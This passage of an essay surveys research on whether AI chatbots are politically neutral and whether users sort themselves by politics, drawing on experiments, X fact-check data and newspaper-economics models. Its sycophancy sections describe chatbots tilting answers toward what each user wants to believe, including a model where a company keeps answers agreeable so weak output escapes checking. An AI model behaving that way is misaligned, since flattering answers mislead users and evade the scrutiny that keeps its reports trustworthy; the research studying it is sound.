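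Equal approval helps a minority that counts as a side, because a side with 20 percent of the public gets as much weight as one with 80 percent. The researchers use this to answer critics who say that treating unequal groups equally just preserves the existing balance of power. They add that openly favouring the weaker side would drive the other side away, and that people often disagree about which side is weaker. But a group too small to count as a side has almost no influence on the result. Transgender athletes, for instance, have far more at stake than most people in the dispute over which teams they may join, yet their approval would barely change the average of a much larger side.

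Finally, all the participants lived in the United States; 45 percent were conservatives, 40 percent liberals and 15 percent moderates. The researchers would like to see the method tried elsewhere, and it could be, since it needs only people's positions and their ratings. The scores could be much lower in a more bitter conflict. In his essay for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stray guessed that the best possible answer on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win the approval of only 20 percent of each side. Someone would also have to decide whether to survey Israelis and Palestinians or the people who use the chatbot.

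## Do people choose an AI for its politics?

People can approve of a balanced answer in a survey and still use a different app for their own questions. Political sorting means that people with different politics end up using different AI systems. Experiments and records from X both show some sorting, but much of it seems to depend on the systems' names. Researchers know far less about how much depends on the systems' answers.

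### Partisan products and partisan reputations

A few companies offer openly conservative chatbots, such as Gab's Arya and Truth Search from Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. In 2025 Brookings gave these two and five mainstream chatbots the Political Compass Test and a 16-question political quiz from Pew. The researchers asked each question three times, each time in a new chat, and used the most common answer.

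Arya scored as the most conservative of the seven on both social and economic questions, and Pew's quiz put it in the furthest-right group, "faith and flag conservative". Asked to rate the parties from 0 to 100, it gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70, while nearly all the others gave both parties 50 or didn't answer. Arya's answers also varied between attempts on 42.5 percent of the questions, and it sometimes garbled the options, turning "Strongly agree" into "agreeStrongly".

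These results seem inconsistent with the Washington Post's 2026 test, in which half of Arya's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. Gab may have changed the model between the tests, or Arya's training may have changed its multiple-choice answers without much changing how it argues when it writes freely.

Truth Search runs on Perplexity, a general AI search service, and its answers were left of centre on both quizzes. Truth Social seems to have changed mainly the sources, so someone who chose Truth Search for its politics would have got fairly liberal answers with conservative citations. Truth Search cited the same few conservative outlets whatever the question, often for articles that had little to do with it. When the researchers asked about public funding for broadcasters, it cited one article on the subject and others on education, the Chinese Communist Party and Trump's visit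 to the United Nations.

Brookings gives no usage figures for either product, so its comparison can't show how large the market for openly partisan chatbots is. Most of the evidence on whether people choose an AI for its politics comes from general-purpose systems with political reputations, especially Grok.

Musk has publicly worked on Grok's reputation. In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called this idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates". Brookings found that Grok had moved right on the Political Compass, but Pew's quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal". PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branking* reports that Manny Rayner of the University of South Australia compared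 Grok 4 with other leading models on controversial topics and found that their judgements were much alike.

Grok's answers may since have moved closer to its conservative reputation. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok 4.3 leaned significantly more conservative than Grok 3. Grok 4.3 no longer adapted its answers on abortion to suit liberal users, but it still did so for conservative ones.

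A company's reputation with each party can also have little to do with what its chatbot writes. American readers in 2025 rated OpenAI's models as the most left-leaning, but the company has a better reputation among Republicans than among Democrats. In an annual poll reported by Axios (2026), its reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) mentions a left-wing movement called "QuitGPT". Left-wing users who leave ChatGPT for political reasons are probably not leaving because its answers are too left-wing.

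### The model-choice experiment

The most direct test of political sorting is *Political identity drives choice of large language models—even when accuracy is incentivized* (2026), an experiment by Michael Heseltine, Christopher Bail and three colleagues. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, a companion paper by Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), describes the experiment's design and main results.

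In the experiment, 1,884 Americans evaluated answers from four AI systems and later chose a system for a task that paid them for accuracy. The researchers randomly varied whether participants saw the systems' brand names or neutral labels, and whether they started with political or general knowledge questions.

Democrats' and Republicans' choices differed by 10.3 percentage points in the first task and by 19.9 points in the later, paid task. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. Seventy-one percent of participants went back to a model they had preferred earlier, compared with the 25 percent expected if people picked among four models at random.

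If there were only two models and the parties' choices mirrored each other, a gap of 19.9 points would mean that about 60 percent of each party picked the model closer to its politics and 40 percent picked the other. That is a noticeable difference, but many Democrats and Republicans would still be using the same system.

When no money is at stake, people may answer a question about brands by cheering for their side. Payment gives them a reason to stop, but the party gap was still there. The results don't show that the money widened the gap, because the paid task also came later, when participants had seen more of the systems' answers.

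Participants did not necessarily give up accuracy for politics. A Republican who believed that Grok was the most accurate system would have chosen it to earn the money. The payment makes it less likely that people chose a system they thought was worse just because they liked its politics.

The word "drives" in the paper's title is also a little strong. The researchers could randomly assign brand names but not party membership, and Democrats and Republicans differ in other ways that affect their use of technology. In *The Politics of AI*, a study of US workers, 30.1 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after accounting for education. It is less obvious why education would lead someone to prefer Grok to Claude, but it could still explain part of the gap between the parties in that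 preference.

The gap doesn't reveal how much people care about a model's politics, either. Törnberg and colleagues use a simple formula for the two-model case:

gap = tanh(α × d)

Here α is how sensitive people are to a model's politics, and d is half the difference between a user's perceived distances from the two models, on a political scale from −1 to 1. The function tanh rises with α × d toward 1, which would mean complete sorting. If d is 0.10, a gap of 19.9 points implies an α of about 2. If d is 0.05, the same gap implies an α of about 4. Nobody has measured d, so the participants may have cared a lot about a small difference or less about a bigger one.

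### Choosing a name or choosing answers

Comparing named and unnamed systems can help separate the effect of a brand from the effect of its answers. When the labels are neutral, participants can judge only the answers they have read, so a party gap must come from something in them, such as slant or tone. Participants who see names can also draw on what they already think of Elon Musk or OpenAI. If the gap were 20 points with names and 5 points without, reputation would account for about three quarters of the gap with names.

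Törnberg and colleagues report the party gaps only for all participants together, so that split is unknown. They do report loyalty separately for the groups with and without names, as a bonus ρ for the model a person chose previously. With four models, ρ = log(3p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who choose the same model again. Their values of 2.31 with names and 1.72 without correspond to repeat rates of about 77 and 65 percent.

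So brand names seem to make people more loyal to a model, but most of the loyalty was there without them. People who had never seen a brand name still returned to the same model far more often than they would have by chance. They may have liked its politics, but they may also have found it more useful or stuck with what they knew.

Democrats who prefer Claude also don't seem to be looking for the most left-wing answers available. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that in the Washington Post's test, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43 percent of the time and both sides 57 percent. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments almost twice as often. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different model versions.

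A smaller experiment measured how people choose when their only information is a political cue. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots on the same OpenAI model. One searched only left-leaning news sites and the other only right-leaning ones, and each had instructions to reflect the matching ideology. The researchers asked 293 Americans to pick one. They listed some of each bot's sources, such as The Guardian and Mother Jones for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, but didn't describe either bot as liberal or conservative.

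| Participants | Chose the left-leaning bot | Chose the right-leaning bot |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 88.8% | 11.2% |
| Moderates | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Conservatives | 35.8% | 64.2% |

Liberals and conservatives differed by 53 points, far more than in the experiment with four systems. That makes sense, because participants had only two options and knew almost nothing about them besides the list of outlets. They chose before reading any answers, so the result measures how much the sources influenced their choice and doesn't show that anyone preferred slanted answers.

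More than a third of the conservatives and most of the moderates chose the left-leaning bot. A list that includes Breitbart and Newsmax may have put off people who would have accepted a milder conservative source. The left-leaning bot was slightly more accurate, but participants could not have known this when they chose.

### Asking Grok or Perplexity

On the social network X, people can tag the AI system Grok in a reply and ask it whether a post is true. According to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*, that question was the most common message to Grok in the six months after tagging became available.

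Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that people sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and for Perplexity it was the other way round.

If Grok's users were mostly Republican just because X's users were, Perplexity's users on X should have been mostly Republican too. The opposite pattern suggests that people's politics affected which bot they asked. But Perplexity was less famous, so the people who knew to tag it may have been unusual in ways unrelated to politics. Tagging a bot is also public, and some users may choose one partly with their readers in mind.

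The two bots' verdicts differed less than their audiences might suggest. Both were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, so a Republican who asked Grok hoping for a more favorable verdict would often have been disappointed. The bots gave the same rating to 52.6 percent of the posts they both checked. For 13.6 percent, one bot rated the claim true and the other rated it false.

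Users had little reason to prefer either bot for its accuracy. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, a difference far too small to mean much with so few posts. The human fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64 percent of the time.

Renault and colleagues then ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, which gives better evidence about brands. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Grok's name evidently has a political meaning that Perplexity's doesn't, at least for now. Truth Social had built its own chatbot on Perplexity, but that apparently didn't make Perplexity's name partisan.

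### News with an AI label

People who want a source without a political side might welcome news written by a machine. Some psychologists think that people see algorithms as more objective than human journalists. Others have found "algorithmic aversion", a reluctance to trust a machine with a task that people usually do.

*Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* (Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,011 Americans. Each participant saw five pairs of made-up social media posts with news headlines and said which story in each pair they trusted more and which they would rather read. The posts were attributed to Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or an invented outlet called "AI News", which supposedly published stories without human involvement. The researchers also varied whether the post named a human author, an AI author or no author, along with other features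 such as the story's slant, its subject and how popular the post seemed.

Because the researchers varied these features independently, they could estimate the label's effect separately from the story's. Participants strongly preferred outlets on their own side. They rated AI-attributed news as badly as news from the other side, both for trust and for willingness to read it, although the researchers had expected it to fall between the two. The pattern was the same for divisive and less divisive subjects, whatever participants thought of AI beforehand.

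This is evidence of selective exposure, people's tendency to seek sources that agree with them, and it shows that a machine's supposed neutrality isn't enough to overcome it. But AI News was an unknown outlet competing with famous ones, and people who object to a newspaper without journalists may still be willing to ask a chatbot questions. The participants were also choosing stories rather than an assistant for everyday use. The result is evidence against the idea that people will turn to AI because it seems neutral, but we can't infer much from it about which chatbot they'll pick once they've decided to use one.

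### Liking balance and choosing sides

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people express when asked, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what people choose. In Hall's survey with Westwood and Grimmer, Democrats, Republicans and independents all said they preferred unslanted answers, but people's choices of models, bots and headlines seem to reveal a different preference.

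Part of the conflict may come from what people were choosing. In the survey, they rated answers without knowing which company had produced them, whereas on X they chose a system and saw its name first. Suppose every user wanted a neutral chatbot. Republicans who had heard that most chatbots lean left might choose Grok because Musk promotes it as "truth-seeking", while Democrats who distrusted Musk might choose Claude. The parties would then favor different systems even though nobody wanted a slanted one.

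The stated preference isn't entirely solid either. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, people approved slightly less of balanced answers than of answers that took their own side. Hall suspects that people are drawn to agreeable chatbots anyway, and in Free Systems cites research in which people preferred chatbots that shared their political views, even though these chatbots left them less informed.

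Price and quality could also hide a political preference or make it irrelevant, since most people don't use AI mainly for politics. A conservative programmer whose employer pays for Claude will probably use Claude, and someone who already has ChatGPT on their phone may never try anything else. An experiment that puts four systems side by side removes these obstacles, so it may overstate how much people sort themselves by politics in daily life. But if most people stick with their first choice, a small political preference at the start could affect which system they use for years.

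An experiment could separate most of these explanations by letting people choose among versions of one model that differ only in their politics. Törnberg and colleagues trained copies of the same open models to favour Democratic or Republican answers. They propose a basic form of this experiment, a blinded choice between such copies, which they say is still needed to test whether users respond to the political differences themselves.

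A fuller version would also include a balanced copy, because people can't show a preference for neutrality if every option has a slant. Some participants would see no names, and others would see familiar brand names shuffled among the copies. If, without names, Republicans still chose the right-leaning copy and Democrats the left-leaning one, they would be choosing based on content. If Republicans chose the copy named Grok even when it leaned left, they would be choosing based on brand. If most people in both parties chose the balanced copy, their choices would match what they say in surveys.

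The participants would need to use the copies for several weeks, for ordinary tasks as well as politics, because a preference that appears in a ten-minute study may fade or grow with use. Varying the price and quality of the copies would show how much more people will pay, or how much quality they will give up, for one that fits their politics. AI companies could learn even more from their own users. Hall suggests they measure how much more people use a chatbot that quietly adapts to their politics than one that openly asks them to choose a viewpoint.

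## How far does the comparison with partisan media hold?

LeCun likens AI assistants to the press, arguing that people need a variety of assistants just as they need a variety of newspapers. Economists have studied for decades why newspapers and broadcasters take sides. Some of the causes they found also apply to chatbots, but others are absent or work in the opposite direction.

### From party papers to cable news

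Early American newspapers often worked directly for politicians. Thomas Jefferson, as secretary of state, used State Department money to pay Philip Freneau to run a fiercely partisan paper that supported him. *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, 2006) reports that 11 percent of political dailies in large US cities called themselves independent in 1870. By 1920 the share was 62 percent, or 40 percent without the papers that called themselves "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democratic".

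A newspaper could call itself independent and still be biased, so the study also examined what newspapers printed. In the 1850s the word "slander" appeared about a twelfth as often as the neutral word "January", and by the 1920s a thirtieth as often. During the Crédit Mobilier bribery scandal of the early 1870s, many Republican papers left out early news that hurt their party, and later dismissed it as lies. When the Teapot Dome scandal over oil leases broke half a century later, newspapers had mostly dropped the insults. Republican papers still suppressed some stories, but independent papers had become so widespread that most city residents could read those stories there.

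Gentzkow and colleagues attribute the change mainly to economic causes. Wood pulp replaced rags in papermaking, and the real price of newsprint fell by about four-fifths between 1870 and 1910. Faster presses cut the cost of each page. Cities grew, and daily subscriptions nationwide rose from 2.6 million in 1870 to 33 million in 1920. More readers brought in more advertising.

Their economic model shows why this would reduce bias. An owner who prints an important story gains C extra readers, earns a from advertising on each copy and pays c to print it. If the story hurts the owner's party, printing it also costs the owner an amount L in lost political favours or personal satisfaction. The owner prints the story if

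C × (a − c) > L

Suppose an owner would lose $100 in favours by printing the story. If it brings in 5,000 extra readers at half a cent of profit each, it earns $25 and the owner suppresses it. If it brings in 50,000 extra readers at a cent of profit each, it earns $500 and the owner prints it.

The history fits this model, but costs, advertising, city size and competition all changed together, so we can't tell from it which cause mattered most. The researchers estimate that population growth could account for about a third of the rise in independent papers' share of circulation.

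From 1949, the US government's Fairness Doctrine required licensed broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. The government justified this partly by arguing that the airwaves had room for only a limited number of stations, so the market might not supply every important argument. As Hall recounts in Free Systems, critics said the rule led stations to avoid controversy altogether. The Federal Communications Commission repealed it in 1987, partly on the grounds that Americans now had plenty of other sources.

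Cable news, talk radio and later the internet then split the audience, and many of the new outlets had a clear political lean. The repeal alone can't explain partisan cable channels, since the rule had applied to stations with broadcast licences. The number of competing outlets was also growing, which, according to one economic model, could push them further apart politically.

### Why competing papers move apart

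That model comes from *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005). Its readers dislike news that contradicts their beliefs, but they also dislike heavy slant. Newspapers slant a story by choosing what to include, which they can do without printing anything false. If unemployment rises from 6.1 to 6.3 percent, one newspaper can run the headline "Recession Fears Grow" and quote a gloomy economist, while another can run "Turnaround in Sight" and quote a cheerful one.

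Readers' beliefs can be modelled as spread evenly along a line from −1 on the left to +1 on the right. Each newspaper chooses a point on the line to slant towards. If readers dislike slant and disagreement equally, a newspaper's best story lies halfway between the facts and its chosen point. A newspaper with no competitor chooses 0, the middle, as long as readers at both ends will still buy it. Two competing newspapers choose −1.5 and +1.5, further out than any of their readers.

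They do this to avoid a price war. Two similar papers have to undercut each other, while two very different papers can both charge more. The model's equations show what happens if the right-wing paper stays at +1.5 and the left-wing one moves:

| Left-wing paper's position | Its price | Its share of readers | Its revenue per 100 readers in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.33 | 58% | 136 |
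| −1.5 | 3.00 | 50% | 150 |
| −2.5 | 3.33 | 42% | 139 |

Moving towards the middle wins readers but forces the price down. Moving further out raises the price but loses too many readers.

This result depends on papers competing on price. If both papers were free and earned the same advertising revenue from every reader, neither would have a price to protect, and each could win readers by moving towards the middle. That matters for AI because many people use free versions of chatbots. The result also depends on readers having different views. If all readers share a prejudice, competition lowers the papers' prices but leaves both papers slanted towards that prejudice.

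Mullainathan and Shleifer also consider a conscientious person who reads both the left-wing and the right-wing paper. Each paper leaves out facts that help the other side, so this reader can put the whole story together. Competition can therefore make the average reader's news more slanted while giving anyone who reads both papers an accurate picture. This is good support for LeCun's claim that variety is valuable, but only if people use more than one source.

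The history of American newspapers seems to contradict this model, because papers became less partisan as competition grew. The model and the history are compatible if slant has more than one source. Competition weakens a slant that owners or politicians want, since a rival can profit by printing what they suppress, but it can strengthen a slant that readers want.

### When agreement looks like quality

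Gentzkow and Shapiro showed in a 2006 model that readers who care only about accuracy can still prefer a source that agrees with them, because they judge its quality partly by how well its reports fit what they already believe.

Suppose a reader is 80 percent sure that a claim, R, is true and 20 percent sure that its opposite, L, is. The reader thinks a source is equally likely to be perfect or to be choosing between R and L by coin toss. The reader therefore expects a perfect source to report R with 80 percent probability and a coin-tossing source to report it with 50 percent probability. If the source reports R, the reader's probability that it is perfect rises from 50 percent to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 62 percent. If it reports L, that probability falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 29 percent.

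The reader is reasoning correctly, because someone who is fairly sure of a fact should be suspicious of a source that denies it. But this gives a newspaper that wants to be trusted a reason to report R even when its evidence points to L. A second reader, 80 percent sure of L, would trust the newspaper more if it reported L. The two readers could end up with different newspapers even though both want the truth. The same reasoning could explain why Democrats and Republicans in the model-choice experiment still picked different AI systems when they were paid for accuracy.

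A source has less incentive to agree with its readers if they later learn the truth. If L turns out to be true, the chance that a source is perfect drops to zero if it reported R and rises to two-thirds if it reported L. A newspaper therefore has less to gain from agreeing with its readers about who will win next week's election than about what a tax will do to the economy over 20 years.

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) adapts this reasoning to chatbots and finds that agreeing with the user doesn't always make a chatbot look reliable. In the paper's model, a chatbot gives an estimate, such as a number, instead of choosing between R and L. If a user expects economic growth of 2 percent and the evidence points to 6, a chatbot with reliable evidence might give it 90 percent of the weight and answer 5.6, while one with weaker evidence might give it half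 the weight and answer 4. An answer further from the user's expectation is therefore a sign of reliability, so a company that wants a weak chatbot to look strong has an incentive to make it exaggerate.

This remains true if users check every answer equally often. Sycophancy benefits the company only if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones. The company can then protect the weak model from scrutiny by keeping some of its answers close to what the user already believes. The two economists don't measure how people check political answers. But someone who looks up only the claims they dislike would give companies this incentive, even if they never gave an answer a thumbs-up for agreeing with them.

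### Do readers or owners decide the slant?

In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) compared the influence of readers and owners on 429 US daily newspapers. They started with phrases that one party in Congress used much more than the other. In 2005, for example, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. The researchers then measured whether each paper's news articles read more like the speeches of Republicans or Democrats.

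The politics of a newspaper's potential readers explained about 20 percent of the variation in slant. Its owner's identity explained about 4 percent, which was too little to distinguish from zero. Newspapers with the same owner still differed according to their readers' politics. On average, a newspaper's slant was also close to the one the researchers estimated would earn it the most money.

To check whether newspapers were shaping their readers' politics or following them, Gentzkow and Shapiro predicted each area's politics from church attendance, which a local paper is unlikely to change. The relationship between a paper's slant and its readers' politics remained. Their results can't show whether readers enjoyed agreement or mistook it for quality, because either would lead papers to match their readers. The method also compares papers only with one another, so it can't identify an unbiased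 one.

Newspaper owners' weak effect on slant may not carry over to AI. A newspaper chain can publish a conservative paper in one town and a liberal one in another, so an owner who wants profits has good reason to let each paper suit its readers. A chatbot company that offers everyone the same default can't tailor its slant in this way. Musk's public interventions in Grok's behaviour also suggest that an AI owner can have far more influence than the owners of local papers had in 2005.

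Experiments confirm that people respond to the name of a news source. In *Red Media, Blue Media*, Iyengar and Hahn (2009) offered Americans news reports attributed to different outlets. Republicans and conservatives preferred reports attributed to Fox News and avoided CNN and NPR, the public radio network. Democrats and liberals divided their attention equally between CNN and NPR and avoided Fox.

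Iyengar and Hahn also found this selective exposure on "soft" subjects such as crime and travel, and it was stronger among partisans who were more engaged in politics. A party label can therefore influence a choice that has little to do with politics. But the experiment measured what people picked when researchers offered them several outlets, which may be quite different from what they read at home.

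### Advice that is meant to please

A newspaper has to guess what thousands of readers want to hear, while a chatbot answers one person, who may have just said it. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an adviser that knows more than the user and values both accuracy and how well off the user feels, which gives it an incentive to tilt its advice towards what the user would like to believe.

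A user who knows about this incentive can correct for the predictable tilt but still learns less than they would from an honest adviser, because the tilted advice depends less on the facts. If someone hopes that a tax cut will boost the economy, an honest adviser would say whether the likely boost is large or small, while one that wants to please might call either "promising". The user can discount the cheerful tone but can't tell which size of boost to expect.

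A naive user, who underestimates the incentive to please, mistakes the tilt for information. The user's political preferences then distort their beliefs about facts, and people with different preferences can come to disagree more. Learning about the tilt doesn't fully solve the problem. Egorov and Sonin find that greater sophistication can help users interpret advice but also make the advice itself worse. People who already know more do better because they get more informative and less tilted advice.

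The tilt does the most damage when a user's political preferences conflict with their beliefs, whereas the usual worry about echo chambers is that people hear their existing beliefs repeated. A likely reason is that someone who wants a tax cut and already believes it will work needs little reassurance, so an adviser has more to gain by slanting the advice when the user wants the tax cut but suspects it will fail.

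Sycophancy doesn't have to push people apart. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) includes a simple model in which two users with opposite beliefs ask the same AI, which has some evidence but tilts its answers towards what each user already believes. If both users correctly judge how much it does this, they discount the tilt and, on average, move towards the AI's evidence.

Suppose two users start at +10 and −10, and each gives the AI's evidence 40 percent of the weight. On average, the gap between them shrinks from 20 to 12. If the AI leans 3 points further towards each user than they expect, each moves 1.2 points less and the gap shrinks only to 14.4. In this example, the AI's advice would widen the gap only if the unexpected lean exceeded 10 points.

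This model and Egorov and Sonin's differ on how bad the outcome is for naive users, but in both, underestimating sycophancy makes it worse. Both models are theoretical, so they show what could happen under their assumptions but not how common naive users are.

### Private and tailored answers

Chatbot conversations are mostly private, which probably makes people less likely to choose a chatbot by its slant than a news source. People are drawn to partisan media partly for the company of others who share their views. In Free Systems, Hall describes Bluesky as the social network of the progressive left and X as leaning right. People go to these networks to talk to one another, so they have a reason to join the one their allies use. Nobody meets other users in a private chat, so a conservative gains no company by choosing the chatbot that other conservatives use.

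But privacy also makes slant harder to expose. In 1872 a Democratic editor could read what a Republican paper had printed and attack it the next day. Rival companies can't read a chatbot's private answers, so a company risks less public embarrassment if its chatbot flatters users. Even if people sort themselves less by politics, they may still get slanted answers.

Tailoring should also make people less likely to sort themselves into different products by politics. To please both conservatives and liberals, a newspaper has to print something both will tolerate, but a chatbot can give each of them a different answer. If an assistant already agrees with everyone, nobody needs to leave it for a partisan rival. Conservatives and liberals would still get different answers, but from the same product, where the separation is harder to notice.

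Mullainathan and Shleifer point out that a single owner of two newspapers would fit each one to its readers' tastes. Unlike two competing owners, the single owner would have no reason to make either paper more extreme than its readers. By the same logic, one company offering several political versions of a chatbot might produce milder ones than rival companies would.

However, tailoring could weaken the protection that comes from reading both sides, which works because opposing papers leave out different facts. In the newspaper model, someone who reads two sources that slant a story the same way, by 0.4 and 0.6, is still left with a slant of 0.4. A conservative who consults two assistants would be in the same position if both tailored their answers to conservatives.

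### The cost of a model and what people use it for

A leading model costs so much to build that its maker needs customers from both parties, which makes sorting less likely. Big-city newspapers were in a similar position around 1900, when losing half the potential audience cost a paper more than a party could pay it. Hall writes in Free Systems that the market could end up with many models competing on ideology or with a few large ones trying to appear neutral. High costs favour the second outcome.

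A small number of companies does not guarantee moderation. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, even two newspapers will take extreme positions if they compete on price. A company can also avoid most of the cost of building a model by fine-tuning someone else's or putting a partisan search service on top of it, as Truth Social did with Perplexity, though the product's answers may not match its partisan label.

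The newspaper comparison also depends on an assumption that may fail for AI. Gentzkow and colleagues assume that the political reward for suppressing a story doesn't grow with the number of readers, which they acknowledge is a simplification. But a politician might pay far more to influence a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users than one with a few thousand. Governments can also apply pressure through the AI systems they buy, much as nineteenth-century politicians rewarded friendly papers with printing contracts.

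Most people use chatbots for many things besides politics, which should make sorting less likely too. A programmer can run code and see whether it works, which is much clearer feedback than a reader gets from an opinion column. That gives even a strong partisan a reason to choose the better system. Someone who relies on one assistant for code, recipes and letters would also give up a lot by switching over an answer about immigration.

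If partisans avoid even crime and travel stories because of the network's name, as Iyengar and Hahn's findings suggest, they may also avoid asking a chatbot for cooking advice because of its owner. But readers lose nothing by choosing another network's travel story, while people who choose a worse assistant get worse help. Political reputation will therefore probably matter most when the leading systems are about equally good.

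### Hidden sources and AI that acts for its user

Newspaper readers know which paper they are reading and often know its political leaning. A chatbot may draw on sources that the user never sees, or cite a party's newspaper as if it were independent, as happened in the Japanese election test.

Hall's *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* discusses the same experiment and says that systems designed to avoid accusations of bias often repeat political claims instead of evaluating them. A chatbot could therefore give slanted advice because its maker tried to keep it neutral.

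When an AI's sources are hidden, its slant is harder to see, so people are less likely to choose accurately by slant than they are with news. They may be more likely to choose by reputation, since a company's name and its owner's politics are easier to judge than the answers. A Republican might then use Grok and a Democrat might use Claude, each with a mistaken idea of how the two differ.

Another difference is that AI can act for its users, which newspapers don't do for their readers. Hall notes in Free Systems that AI is rapidly becoming an agent that acts and makes decisions on people's behalf, and this is the difference most likely to increase sorting. A reader can ignore a slanted article, but someone who asks an assistant to divide $500 among charities may discover its priorities only after it has sent the money. People who hand over more of these decisions have more reason to want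 an assistant that shares their values.

The effect will depend on the task. Liberals and conservatives both want the cheapest suitable flight and would quickly drop an assistant that booked the wrong one. They may disagree about which charities deserve donations, which news an assistant should put in a morning summary, or how it should answer a letter from a member of Congress.

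## What happens when AI systems adapt to the people who choose them?

A newspaper's slant can follow its readers, and an AI system's can follow its users in two ways. A company may train the next version of its chatbot on feedback from current users, so a chatbot with a mostly conservative audience would move to the right for everybody. Or a chatbot may remember each user and give a conservative and a liberal different answers to the same question. Researchers have produced the first effect only in the laboratory, but they have measured the second in ChatGPT, where it was small on average.

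### Training on a one-sided audience

Törnberg and colleagues call the first process a "centrifugal alignment spiral". People with different politics choose different systems, each system learns from its own users, and the growing difference between the systems separates their users further. The model-choice experiment gave some evidence for the first step. To test the second, the researchers trained two copies of each of three open models (Qwen, Mistral and GPT-OSS), one on mostly Democratic feedback and the other on mostly Republican feedback.

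The feedback came from simulated users. The researchers picked 500 Pew survey questions that divided the parties, and each original model wrote eight answers to every question. Fifty simulated users then each chose a best and a worst answer. About 90 percent of these users were Democrats for one copy and Republicans for the other. A simulated Democrat always preferred the available answer that was most popular among Democrats in Pew's data. If real Democrats had split 52 to 48, every simulated Democrat would still have chosen the majority's answer, so this feedback was more uniform than real people's would be.

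The researchers then asked both copies of each model 160 other questions that divided the parties. The Qwen copies answered 40.9 percent of them differently, the GPT-OSS copies 20.6 percent, and the Mistral copies 12.1 percent.

Some of those differences may be accidental, because the study didn't include pairs of copies trained on the same mixture of users. Their direction is better evidence, because in all five runs for each model, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, relatively more popular with Democrats. For any one model, the chance of this happening by luck is 1 in 32.

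The copies differed much less when they were trained more lightly. With one pass through the data instead of two, and a third of the learning rate, the Qwen copies differed on only 3.1 percent of the questions and the Mistral copies on 3.8 percent. A company that trained its model lightly on a partisan audience might hardly notice an effect.

The feedback also changed answers on subjects it didn't cover. The researchers divided the questions into four areas, such as economic policy and foreign policy, trained the copies without one area, and tested them on it. Qwen's copies still differed on 39.8 percent of questions with one wording of the instructions and 33.7 percent with another. For Mistral, a consistent political difference carried over mainly to economic and welfare questions, and for GPT-OSS its direction varied. The foreign policy test had only eight questions, so its result is weak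 evidence by itself.

### Mixing the feedback

One remedy is to pool feedback, so that every system learns from the same broad public. Törnberg and colleagues tested this on an even smaller version of Qwen by gradually replacing each copy's partisan users with simulated users drawn from the whole survey population.

| Share of feedback from the general population | Questions on which the two copies differed |
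|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The researchers ran each mixture only once, but a separate test with the same settings as the first row found a difference of 26.9 percent instead of 31.9. Chance could therefore account for about five points, far less than the fall in the table. That much noise also weakens their finding that the copies moved further apart as the number of simulated users per question rose from 10 to 20 to 50.

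### When differences grow and when they fade

A single round of training can't show whether the process feeds on itself, so the researchers simulated 5,000 users and four models over 100 rounds. Each user has a fixed political position x, from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and each model has a position z that can change. A model's appeal to a user is

U = −α|x − z| + ρ

As before, α is how much users care about political fit and ρ is a bonus for the model they chose last time. The bonus is zero in the main runs. The probability of choosing a model is e^U for that model divided by the sum of e^U for all the models. Each model then moves according to

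new z = z + η(f − z) − λz

Here f is the average feedback from the model's own users, η is how strongly the model responds to it, and λ is the strength of the pull back towards the centre. In the main runs, α is 4, η is 0.05 and λ is 0.01.

A simpler version with two models shows how this works. Put the models at −0.1 and 0.1, and let half the users be at −0.4 and half at 0.4. For a right-wing user, the right-hand model's appeal is −4 × 0.3 = −1.2 and the other's is −4 × 0.5 = −2.0. These numbers give a 69 percent chance of choosing the right-hand model. By symmetry, 69 percent of that model's audience is right-wing, so its average feedback is 0.69 × 0.4 − 0.31 × 0.4, or about 0.152. The update is

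0.1 + 0.05 × (0.152 − 0.1) − 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1016

The model has moved slightly outwards, so the next round starts from a wider gap. If α is 2 instead of 4, right-wing users choose the right-hand model only 60 percent of the time. That model's average feedback is then about 0.079, which is below its position of 0.1, so the update moves it inwards to 0.098. Over many rounds, the two models move out to about −0.26 and 0.26 when α is 4, but come together when α is 2.

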